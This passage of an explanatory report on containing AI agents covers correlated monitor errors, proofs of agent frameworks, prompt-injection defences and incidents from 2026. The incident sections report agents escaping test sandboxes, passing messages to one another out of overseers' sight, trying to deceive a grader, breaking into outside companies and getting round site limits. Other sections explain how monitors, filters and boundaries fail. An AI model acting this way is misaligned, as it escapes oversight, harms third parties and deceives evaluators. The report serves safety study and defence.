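In practice, assessors must estimate both probabilities, and the same doubt may affect both. For example, if A fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood what the system was supposed to do, which would be a reason to distrust B too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance for causes common to both channels. They suggest one in 100,000, the limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about such causes.

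| A fails on | Chance that B is imperfect | Product | With the allowance for common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 demand in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 demand in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The second row has much better channels, but the total risk only halves because common causes now account for nearly all of it.

An incident in February 2005 shows how a common cause can defeat a separate monitor. Two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel. The healthier one was supposed to control the pumps, but a fault blocked its commands. A third device measured the fuel separately and could warn of low levels, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its warnings unless both fuel computers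 had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

### What remains when an adversary picks the demands

The figure *p*_A describes demands that arrive at random. An agent that searches for A's weaknesses might make it fail nearly every time, so a cautious engineer should set *p*_A to 1. The bound becomes:

P(system fails) ≤ *p*_B.

In the table's first row, the product rises from one in 100,000 to one in 100, a thousandfold loss of protection. But the remaining 1 percent is the probability that B contains any exploitable fault at all, so it does not grow with the number of attempts. If B has no such fault, an agent could try a million different actions and none would get through. By contrast, repeated attempts can defeat a gate that wrongly approves even 5 percent of unsafe actions.

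If B has a fault and the agent finds it, the agent may be able to use it repeatedly. The allowance for common causes also needs to be reconsidered, because assessors chose it with accidents in mind, and an agent might deliberately look for whatever the channels share.

The strongest evidence for a low *p*_B comes from analysing the design, including proofs like those for seL4. A proof alone does not guarantee that a channel is perfect, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, but they admit that in 2012 nobody had experience estimating them.

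A claim that a monitor is perfect also applies only to a stated failure. The service that caps an agent's payments at £1,000 a day could plausibly be perfect at enforcing that cap, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that guards this reliable can support very strong claims about a system that contains AI. But a language model can't plausibly be perfect at recognising misleading emails, so developers have to rely on several imperfect monitors to catch harms that depend on meaning.

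### Different language models, similar mistakes

Those monitors will usually be language models, and different companies' models may have learned from much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

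That measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often two monitors would miss the same harmful action. Another of their results is more relevant. When they used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. An AI monitor could overlook an agent's errors for the same reason.

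Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between models, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models' errors are equally variable, averaging their forecasts removes only about 15 percent of the error variance, compared with 67 percent if the errors were uncorrelated.

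It is unclear whether better models will have more varied blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. But *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that programs written by stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The tasks may explain the difference, since all models see the same plausible wrong answer in a multiple-choice question, while a program can be faulty in many ways.

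### What voting among models achieved

Nogueira and colleagues tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems. Taking the majority result of five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88 to 91 percent. That was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24 percent. Changing the models' instructions made almost no difference, which suggests that giving one model several monitoring roles would add little protection. The programs were also more likely to fail together on unusual inputs, such as those at the limits of what the problem allowed.

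In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They accepted 48 programs, written in three programming languages with models from several companies. Two or more programs failed on 429 of every million inputs, compared with about 115 if the programs had failed independently. Most of the shared failures had the same cause. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

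Majority voting among three programs cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million. One program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. That program failed on 10,469 inputs, while no group of three failed on more than 419. Voting protects well against one unusually bad program, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the programs share.

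Majority voting can be less accurate than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of legal questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting gives no way to tell which one.

A single dissenting result is more useful with monitors, because developers can let any one monitor block an action, but this also causes more false alarms. If each of 15 monitors wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary actions, and their mistakes are independent, the group will block 14 percent of ordinary actions.

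*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) tested a compromise for agents that manage cloud computers. A panel of different models, each with a role such as security auditor or database administrator, votes on every proposed change. Riskier changes need more support, and some roles have a veto. The panel approved 0.3 percent of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5 percent for a single model. If each model missed 18.5 percent of unsafe changes, fully independently of the others, and could veto any change, matching the panel's result would take between three and four models.

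This is the most encouraging result for panels of models, but He and Yu work for the company behind the system, wrote the test scenarios and left ambiguous ones out of the safety results. The validators also read the same proposal and much of the same evidence. He and Yu list hidden instructions as a threat, and one in either the proposal or the shared evidence could mislead several validators at once. Validators may also influence one another if they can see one another's votes.

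### Fewer demands on the last safeguard

The strongest case for using several different monitors is that, placed in front of the last safeguard, they reduce how often it has to work. This argument does not assume that the monitors fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby calculate risk by multiplying a protection system's probability of failure by the rate at which demands reach it, so engineers can reduce the risk by lowering either.

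Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions a year, and the last safeguard lets through one in every 1,000 attempts that reach it. On its own, it would let through about one harmful action a year. If an AI monitor stops 99 percent of the attempts first, only ten a year reach the last safeguard, and it lets one through about once a century.

This calculation works only if the last safeguard handles the remaining ten actions as well as it would have handled the other 990. Those ten got past the AI monitor, so they are probably the hardest for any similar monitor to catch. In the earlier example of two monitors with the same blind spots, the second misses only 0.51 percent of all demands, but 49 percent of those that get past the first.

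The last safeguard should therefore work differently from the monitors in front of it, as the hard-wired channel at Sizewell B does. A payment cap is a good choice because it depends on the total amount paid, and a well-disguised fraud counts towards that total like any other payment.

Diverse monitors can also give a warning when they disagree. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs control the slats and flaps on the wings, and a large difference between their outputs makes the system disconnect. Backup procedures then allow a safe landing. Swedish railway engineers used a similar pair of programs around Gothenburg, where a disagreement turned the signals red. Developers could likewise hold an agent's action and alert staff whenever one monitor flags it.

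Using different monitors helps against an agent that needs several attempts. If two monitors each miss half of the difficult demands, independently of each other and from one demand to the next, the chance that both miss five different demands in a row is about 0.1 percent. But staff have to act on the first alarm. If they dismiss it and let the agent continue, it can keep trying until it finds an action that neither monitor catches.

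## Can a boundary be proved safe for every action an agent could take?

Tests of a monitor cover only the actions that someone tried, and an agent can take others. A mathematical proof can cover every action, as the seL4 proofs do for programs running on a kernel. In *Containment Verification*, Royce Moon and Lav Varshney apply this idea to an *agentic framework*, the software that turns a model's output into file reads, tool calls and other effects.

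### The model as an unknown input

Moon and Varshney represent the AI model as a procedure with no code inside, declared only to return an action of a permitted type, such as "read this file" or "call this tool". Verification engineers call this a *havoc oracle*. Because nothing specifies how the procedure chooses an action, the proof must show that the framework obeys the policy for every action of a permitted type, at every step.

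The proof compares two descriptions of the framework. The specification, M, describes what the framework should do. The operational model, I, describes step by step what it does. In both, an action *a* taken in state *s* produces an effect *e* and a new state *s*′. A refused action produces the effect "none". Write Π_M(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) for the statement that a step of M obeys the policy, and Π_I for the same statement about I. The theorem has four conditions:

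1. Every step that M can take, after any sequence of actions, obeys Π_M.
2. M and I start in matching states.
3. Whenever their states match and I responds to an action with some effect, M can respond to the same action with a matching effect, and their new states match too.
4. If a step of M obeys Π_M, the matching step of I obeys Π_I.

The conclusion is that, for every AI model and every step of every run of I:

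Π_I(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′).

The proof is by induction on the steps of any run of I, with any model choosing the actions. The states match at the start by condition 2. If they match before a step of I, then by condition 3 M has a step with the same action, after which they match again. So the whole run has a counterpart in M with the same actions. Every step of the counterpart obeys the policy, because condition 1 covers every sequence of actions. By condition 4, every step of the original run therefore obeys the policy too.

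### One forbidden deletion

Suppose an agent tidies a server. Its only type of action is delete(path), and it may delete only files in the folder /scratch. In M, the framework works out which file the path leads to, deletes the file if it is in /scratch, and otherwise does nothing.

The agent returns delete("/records/payroll"). The verifier considered two cases for an arbitrary path, without checking this one individually. If the path leads to a file in /scratch, the effect is a deletion that the policy allows. If it leads anywhere else, the effect is "none", which the policy also allows. The second case covers the payroll file and every other forbidden path the agent could write.

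Suppose a programmer mistakenly wrote I to check only that the text of the path begins with "/scratch/". In a path, ".." means "go up one folder", so delete("/scratch/../records/payroll") passes the check and deletes the payroll file. The same action has no effect in M, so condition 3 fails. The verifier then rejects the proof, and the programmer finds the mistake before any agent runs.

But if the specification and the policy contain the same mistake, they agree, so the proof succeeds and the agent can still delete the payroll file. For example, the policy that Moon and Varshney verified requires a path to start with the name of the workspace folder. Unless other software resolves each path before the check, that rule could permit reads outside the workspace.

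### The PocketFlow proof

PocketFlow is a framework of about 100 lines in which developers describe an agent as a graph of steps. Moon and Varshney verified the loop that moves from one step to the next, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The agent has four types of action. Under the policy's three rules, the agent may read files only in the workspace, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny then translated the verified program into Python. When they ran the Python version on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted ones.

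Formal specifications take a lot of expert work, so Moon and Varshney had Claude models write them. This carries an obvious risk. A model that sees the code may simply describe it, and any program satisfies a description of itself. In the main design, the model therefore derived the safety property from the interface and a template, without access to the code. Each specification also had to pass three checks:

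- Dafny can parse it and finds no type errors.
- The proof fails when the pipeline strips out most of its content. If it still succeeded, the specification would demand almost nothing.
- The proof fails when a language model inserts a plausible mistake.

The pipeline ran on two example agents, with and without access to the code. Every specification passed, and Dafny took at most 2.5 seconds to verify each path through an agent's graph. But one specification placed no restriction on what the second agent read, and none of the three checks detected this. The agent read documents, and the template had no field for documents. With access to the code, the language model left the template's list of tool calls empty. The rule that every listed call must use an approved tool was then true because the list had no entries.

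### What the proof takes for granted

The *trusted base* is everything that must work as assumed for the guarantee to hold. For PocketFlow, it includes the policy, the definitions that match I to M, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the model's text into a typed action. It also includes *effect exclusivity*, Moon and Varshney's term for the assumption that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the modelled interface.

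If the agent can also run Python directly or open its own network connection, the theorem remains true but doesn't cover those effects. It also doesn't cover flaws beneath the framework. Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that researchers disclosed in April 2026, had existed for nearly a decade and let an ordinary program gain full privileges. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend a sandbox beneath the verified framework.

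They stress that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable, which is correct for actions that go through the interface. But confidence in effect exclusivity can weaken, because a more capable model may find a way around the interface that earlier models missed.

| Premise | What the proof establishes | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nothing | Effect exclusivity |
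| Enforcement | The operational model obeys the policy for every sequence of actions | The running program and the computer behave as modelled |
| Adequacy | Nothing | The policy forbids the harm |
| Independence | Repeated or carefully chosen attempts through the interface do not help the agent | The agent cannot alter the framework or the systems beneath it |
| Recovery | A refused action has no modelled effect | It is safe to leave the task at that point |

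The guarantee does not cover truthfulness because the policy can refer only to actions, their arguments, their effects and the recorded state. For example, it can require an agent to query the sales database before sending a sales report, but it cannot require the report to be accurate. In *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, ElBendary (2026) similarly distinguishes structure from meaning in multi-agent systems.

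### Tracking where data came from

The same action can be right or wrong depending on where its details came from. An agent should use an email address that its user provides, but an attacker may have planted an address that the agent finds on a web page. Security researchers use the term *indirect prompt injection* for attacks that hide instructions in material an agent will read.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, defends against this by dividing the agent's work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the team's messages and tell him that the meeting is at three:

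1. A *privileged* model sees only the request. It writes a short program that reads the messages, extracts an address and sends Bob the time.
2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before the interpreter sends anything, a policy inspects the tags and allows or denies the call.

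If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward everything to an attacker, the privileged model never receives it, so the program has no forwarding step. The message could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, which the policy in step 5 is meant to catch.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states the guarantee in two parts. The first, *control-flow integrity*, is that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan based only on trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch the agent follows but cannot add one. The second is that every tool call obeys the data policies.

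CaMeL's guarantee is weaker than a containment guarantee because it relies on the privileged model. If that model writes a harmful step into the plan, control-flow integrity does not help, and only the data policies can stop the step. CaMeL limits what outsiders can do through an agent, but a containment argument also has to cover what the agent does on its own.

CaMeL also has no machine-checked proof. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises its use of a form of Python for plans, because Python's features make programs hard to analyse and prevent strong guarantees about information flow. Nikolaou and colleagues partly fill this gap by checking each plan before it runs. Their system translates the plan into a finite set of states and examines every path through them, so it can enforce rules about the order of actions, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network.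 They wrote seven unsafe plans, mostly to break rules of this kind. Their system rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, some with planted attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a run in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. When the tasks contained attacks, CaMeL completed 31 percent and SecureClaw completed 57 percent.

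CaMeL's task completion rate varies between tests. In Nikolaou and colleagues' run, it completed 49 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with its policies switched on, about half as many as that paper's own agent. Some tasks require the agent to read an untrusted file and then act on its contents. A strict policy makes these tasks impossible unless somebody can mark the contents as trusted.

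Tags also cause unnecessary refusals, because they record that a value was computed from a secret, not whether it reveals anything. If a program multiplies a salary by zero, the result reveals nothing but still carries the salary's tag. A perfect test would check whether the program's output is the same for every possible secret. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that no procedure can confirm every program that passes this test, and that none can confirm every program that fails it. Two outputs that have matched so far may differ later, and a program that has published nothing may just be slow.

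The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinating agent fetched data on job applicants from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the instruction as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email.

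Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time with no protection, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. They switched off CaMeL's data policies in these tests, so the results measure only the first half of the guarantee.

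### The halting problem and the containment problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no amount of engineering can make containment complete. The argument is based on the halting problem. No procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

To see why, suppose such a procedure existed. Somebody could then write a program that applies the procedure to itself, runs forever if the procedure predicts that it will stop, and stops otherwise, so the prediction would be wrong in either case.

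Now suppose that a procedure Harm(R, D) could always tell whether program R, given input D, will harm people. Take any program T and input I, and build a new program with two instructions:

1. Run T on I, in isolation.
2. Do something harmful.

The new program causes harm exactly when T stops. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so Harm cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem for a superintelligence, which they assume can run any program.

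*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, replies that the proof concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers need to check particular ones. A program that prints one sentence and stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers can write larger programs so that others can verify them. Although *On Controllability of AI* (2020) describes powerful AI systems as uncontainable, it also notes that the proof holds "only for arbitrary programs". *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that the lack of a general test does not prevent people from building particular systems that are provably aligned.

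CSER adds that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This part of the reply is weaker now that agents routinely write and run programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply the argument to such agents. They imagine an agent that asks a computer to run one program and, if that program finishes, asks it to run a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will make the second request requires solving the halting problem for the first program.

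### Why a boundary can refuse instead of predicting

A boundary can block the second request when it arrives, without making that prediction. In Alfonseca and colleagues' own construction, all the harm comes from one named operation, so a boundary that blocks this operation prevents the harm without determining whether T stops. PocketFlow's verified loop likewise checks each action when it arrives, without predicting what the agent will do next.

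The impossibility result also depends on a demanding definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". Without that last condition, refusing everything would trivially solve the problem. Ray proves a version of this for gates on tool calls. If the agent's actions so far comply with a safety rule, blocking the next action can never break the rule.

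Useful boundaries lie between refusing everything and deciding every case correctly. Let O be the set of programs that a gatekeeper has to admit, P the set of all safe programs, and A the set it actually admits. Pérez-Acle's requirement is:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The gatekeeper may refuse any safe program outside O, so it doesn't have to decide whether such a program is safe. A gatekeeper that always gives an answer can meet the requirement exactly when some set between O and P has a membership test that always finishes. The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel is a gatekeeper of this kind. It admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe.

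It is still hard to define what counts as harm. Franco and Gershenson count a program as dangerous if it computes the same thing as a known dangerous program, however it is written. No filter that reads programs can recognise every rewritten version. A boundary around effects doesn't need to, because a rewritten program that deletes the payroll file still has to request the deletion. But the boundary only helps if someone has written a rule about that effect.

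### What refusal costs

Any gatekeeper that admits only safe programs, on evidence that a computer can check, must refuse infinitely many safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to build an example for any such gatekeeper. The program searches for evidence that would get it admitted and does something forbidden if it finds any. Because the gatekeeper admits only safe programs, no such evidence can exist, so the program never does anything forbidden and the gatekeeper must still refuse it.

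Little is lost when a gatekeeper refuses a program like that. The practical problem is that it also refuses ordinary programs that are too complicated for it to clear. Pérez-Acle measured this on all possible machines with three to five internal states, using very simple rules. A rule that admitted only machines with no forbidden operation accepted 71.9 percent of the safe three-state machines but 47.3 percent of the safe five-state ones. When the requirement was to keep a secret, a rule that admitted only machines that publish nothing accepted 35.3 percent of the compliant three-state machines and 10.9 percent of the five-state ones. Better rules would accept more, because an exact check is possible for machines this small.

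A time limit makes every case decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit and see what happens. But Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right must, for some programs, take about as long as the limit. For those programs, checking first saves little time over running the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion for agents with limited memory and running time. The question becomes decidable, but it belongs to a class of problems with no known method that stays practical as the agents grow.

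Refusals can also prevent much of an agent's useful work. When Yu and colleagues tried their airline rules on a second AI model, the agent made 413 booking changes without the rules, of which 54 complied with policy. With the rules, it made 28 changes, of which 26 complied. Violations almost disappeared, but compliant changes also fell by about half.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that engineers could verify a superintelligence only if it were restricted to very limited programs, which could not solve problems such as epidemics or climate change. This is a strong objection to checking the programs themselves. It is a weaker objection to a boundary around their effects, because an agent looking for a vaccine, for example, can run any program inside the boundary. But the vaccine has to leave the boundary to help anyone, and a proof about file deletions and network connections cannot show that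 the vaccine is safe to inject.

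## What happened when capable agents ran inside real boundaries?

Few agents in everyday use run behind a boundary that anyone has proved correct. Most evidence about the boundaries they do have comes from the companies that build them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published long accounts of what had gone wrong with theirs. These accounts are good evidence of how boundaries fail, but a company can disclose only the failures it notices, so they are a poor guide to how often failures happen.

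### Three ways of containing Claude

Anthropic's May 2026 account of how it contains Claude covers three products, each with a different boundary:

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the agent could damage | Who judges risky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The contents of the container | Nobody |
| Claude Code | The user's own computer, in a sandbox | The project folder | The user, normally a software developer |
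| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder the user has shared | Nobody, once the user has chosen the folder |

A container is a walled-off part of a server, and a virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93 percent of the requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, but Anthropic says they paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent can freely change files in the project folder but has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84 percent. The operating system now enforces most of the rules, and the user decides only on the exceptions.

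A sandbox can't prevent harm that happens before it starts running. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the project. Containment did not cover this startup period, and Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested what happens when the harmful instruction comes from the user. The researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included a step to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's safeguards inside the model check for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had apparently asked for the credentials to be sent. Anthropic concludes that only the environment can stop such an attack, by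 blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach. The exercise did not measure how well those controls work, but the reasoning is sound because neither control depends on who gave the instruction.

Anthropic also found that the long-established software running its containers and virtual machines was dependable, while parts it had built itself failed. The most serious failure was in its own network filter, in the Cowork case where a user's files went to an attacker's account. Anthropic attributes the difference to the years skilled attackers have spent testing the older software. The filter may also have failed because it depended on a judgement about which traffic was harmless, whereas the older software only has to keep programs apart. Years of testing for bugs might not have exposed a mistake in that judgement.

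Strong isolation made Cowork less reliable and harder to monitor. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside it could grant an exception. But the product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that handles conversation and planning out of it and left the agent's code inside. Customers' security teams also found that their monitoring software could not track activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but these are less useful for stopping an agent while it is doing damage.

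### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's failure in July 2026 was much more serious. The company was testing how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, and had switched off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, an internally hosted package service that could fetch files from the internet.

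OpenAI assumed that this arrangement isolated the agents from the internet and from one another. Neither assumption was true. The agents got out by exploiting flaws in the package service, some of which nobody had known about. OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a message for other agents in the package service. |
| May 26 | Agents gain internet access. Around this time an internal team notices some of the activity. |
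| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights over the package service. |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the tests. The on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop them. |
| July 4 to 6 | The agents' activity crashes the service. OpenAI investigates and rebuilds it, which erases the messages. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board. |
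| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 19 | An alert about activity on OpenAI's own network starts a new investigation. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly. |

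The agents therefore had internet access for 11 days before the alert that exposed them, and had first obtained it 54 days before that alert. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the people who led the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen an agent using it in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, OpenAI resumed work believing it had fixed the problem.

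At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and keys for several internal systems, along with a limited amount of private data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites Hugging Face's count of roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days. The agents also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used a stranger's account at another company to store files. They gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

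Stopping the agents took longer than detecting them. On July 20, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they were using for messages. On July 25, six days after the alert, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage.

### Which premises failed at OpenAI

Coverage failed because OpenAI had blocked the direct route to the internet but left an indirect one. The block worked when one agent tried to connect directly. But the package service could reach the internet on an agent's behalf, which made it part of the boundary, and OpenAI had not secured it as part of it. In an aircraft, Rushby would have put such a shared service under a management partition that checked every request.

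The flaws in the service were failures of enforcement. The boundary had already proved inadequate in May, without the agents exploiting any flaw, because they could leave messages for one another with the credentials OpenAI had given them for installing software. The rules controlled who could use the service but didn't cover what agents might communicate through it.

Agents acquired administrator rights over a component that was supposed to confine them, so that component was no longer independent of the agents. The runs were not independent of one another either, because agents shared what they found on a message board. An engineer who assessed each run separately would have badly underestimated the risk, because one agent's discovery could help every agent that read the board. Many runs also used the same credential for the package service.

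The July 6 rebuild restored the service but left the cause in place. Within two days of the restart, the agents found a different way to communicate and another way out.

OpenAI's main security lesson is that every objective needs several independent, overlapping controls, and that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". The July environment already had a sandbox, a network block and security monitoring, so having several controls is not enough. OpenAI is now adding separate network controls at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster, and trying to ensure that a compromised program cannot change its own network limits.

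OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate knowing what to look for, and an alert did reach staff on June 27.

### Why so many agents tried to get out

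OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, identify several causes. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.)

The people who wrote the tasks estimated that 30 to 40 percent were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. Because the tasks concerned flaws in published software, agents often tried to get other versions of that software, which led them to the package service. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and some had large enough budgets to run for days. The agents had also read that a grader would check how they had obtained each answer, so they kept looking for ways to deceive it after they had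 worked out the answers.

OpenAI's data support the point about impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The attack on Hugging Face was pointless even as a way to cheat, because OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had found its answer.

A containment argument should not depend on anyone predicting this chain of events, but its causes still affect the risk. Thousands of persistent agents with impossible tasks test a boundary far more often and more thoroughly than a few agents with tasks they can complete. Removing the impossible tasks would have reduced the number of attempts without strengthening the boundary.

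Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI models to read the records. They and OpenAI agreed to leave out how well the safeguards had worked and how the behaviour arose in training. Their findings therefore help to explain why the agents tried to get out, but the explanation of why they were able to comes from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's test environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that the company found six test runs out of 141,006 (about one in 23,500) in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems.

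A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, had left the environments connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions said they were not. Coverage failed because the boundary everyone was relying on did not exist, so Claude did not have to escape from anything.

| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It took credentials from a company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. |
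| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, then used one company's credentials to get further into its systems. |
| An internal research model | 1 | It broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. |

The earliest of these runs dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to three months when the company began its review on July 23. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. It notified the organisations on July 27, and neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything.

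The search had also missed a set of records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in those records that had gone unnoticed since January. It then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants its partners to confirm before each test that the sandbox is sealed, and to check that every task can be solved. A new automatic monitor blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched its recent internal tests for escapes. Models had used various configuration mistakes, but Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems in the tests that used its own sandbox software.

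In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a different kind of problem, in which Claude misused access to real websites. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got round limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

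Most of these look like failures of adequacy. A rule about which connections are allowed does not stop an agent from using the wrong forms on a website it may visit. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for its internal evaluations. That makes coverage much easier to establish, but it also makes the tests less like the conditions in which people use the models.

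### Ordinary mistakes or a limit of containment

People who have studied these events disagree about what they mean for containment. On one view, the events were ordinary security mistakes. Somebody left a connection open, many programs shared a credential, staff dismissed an alert, and a company restarted its tests before it understood what had gone wrong. Security engineers have known how to avoid such mistakes for decades. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it still believes they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

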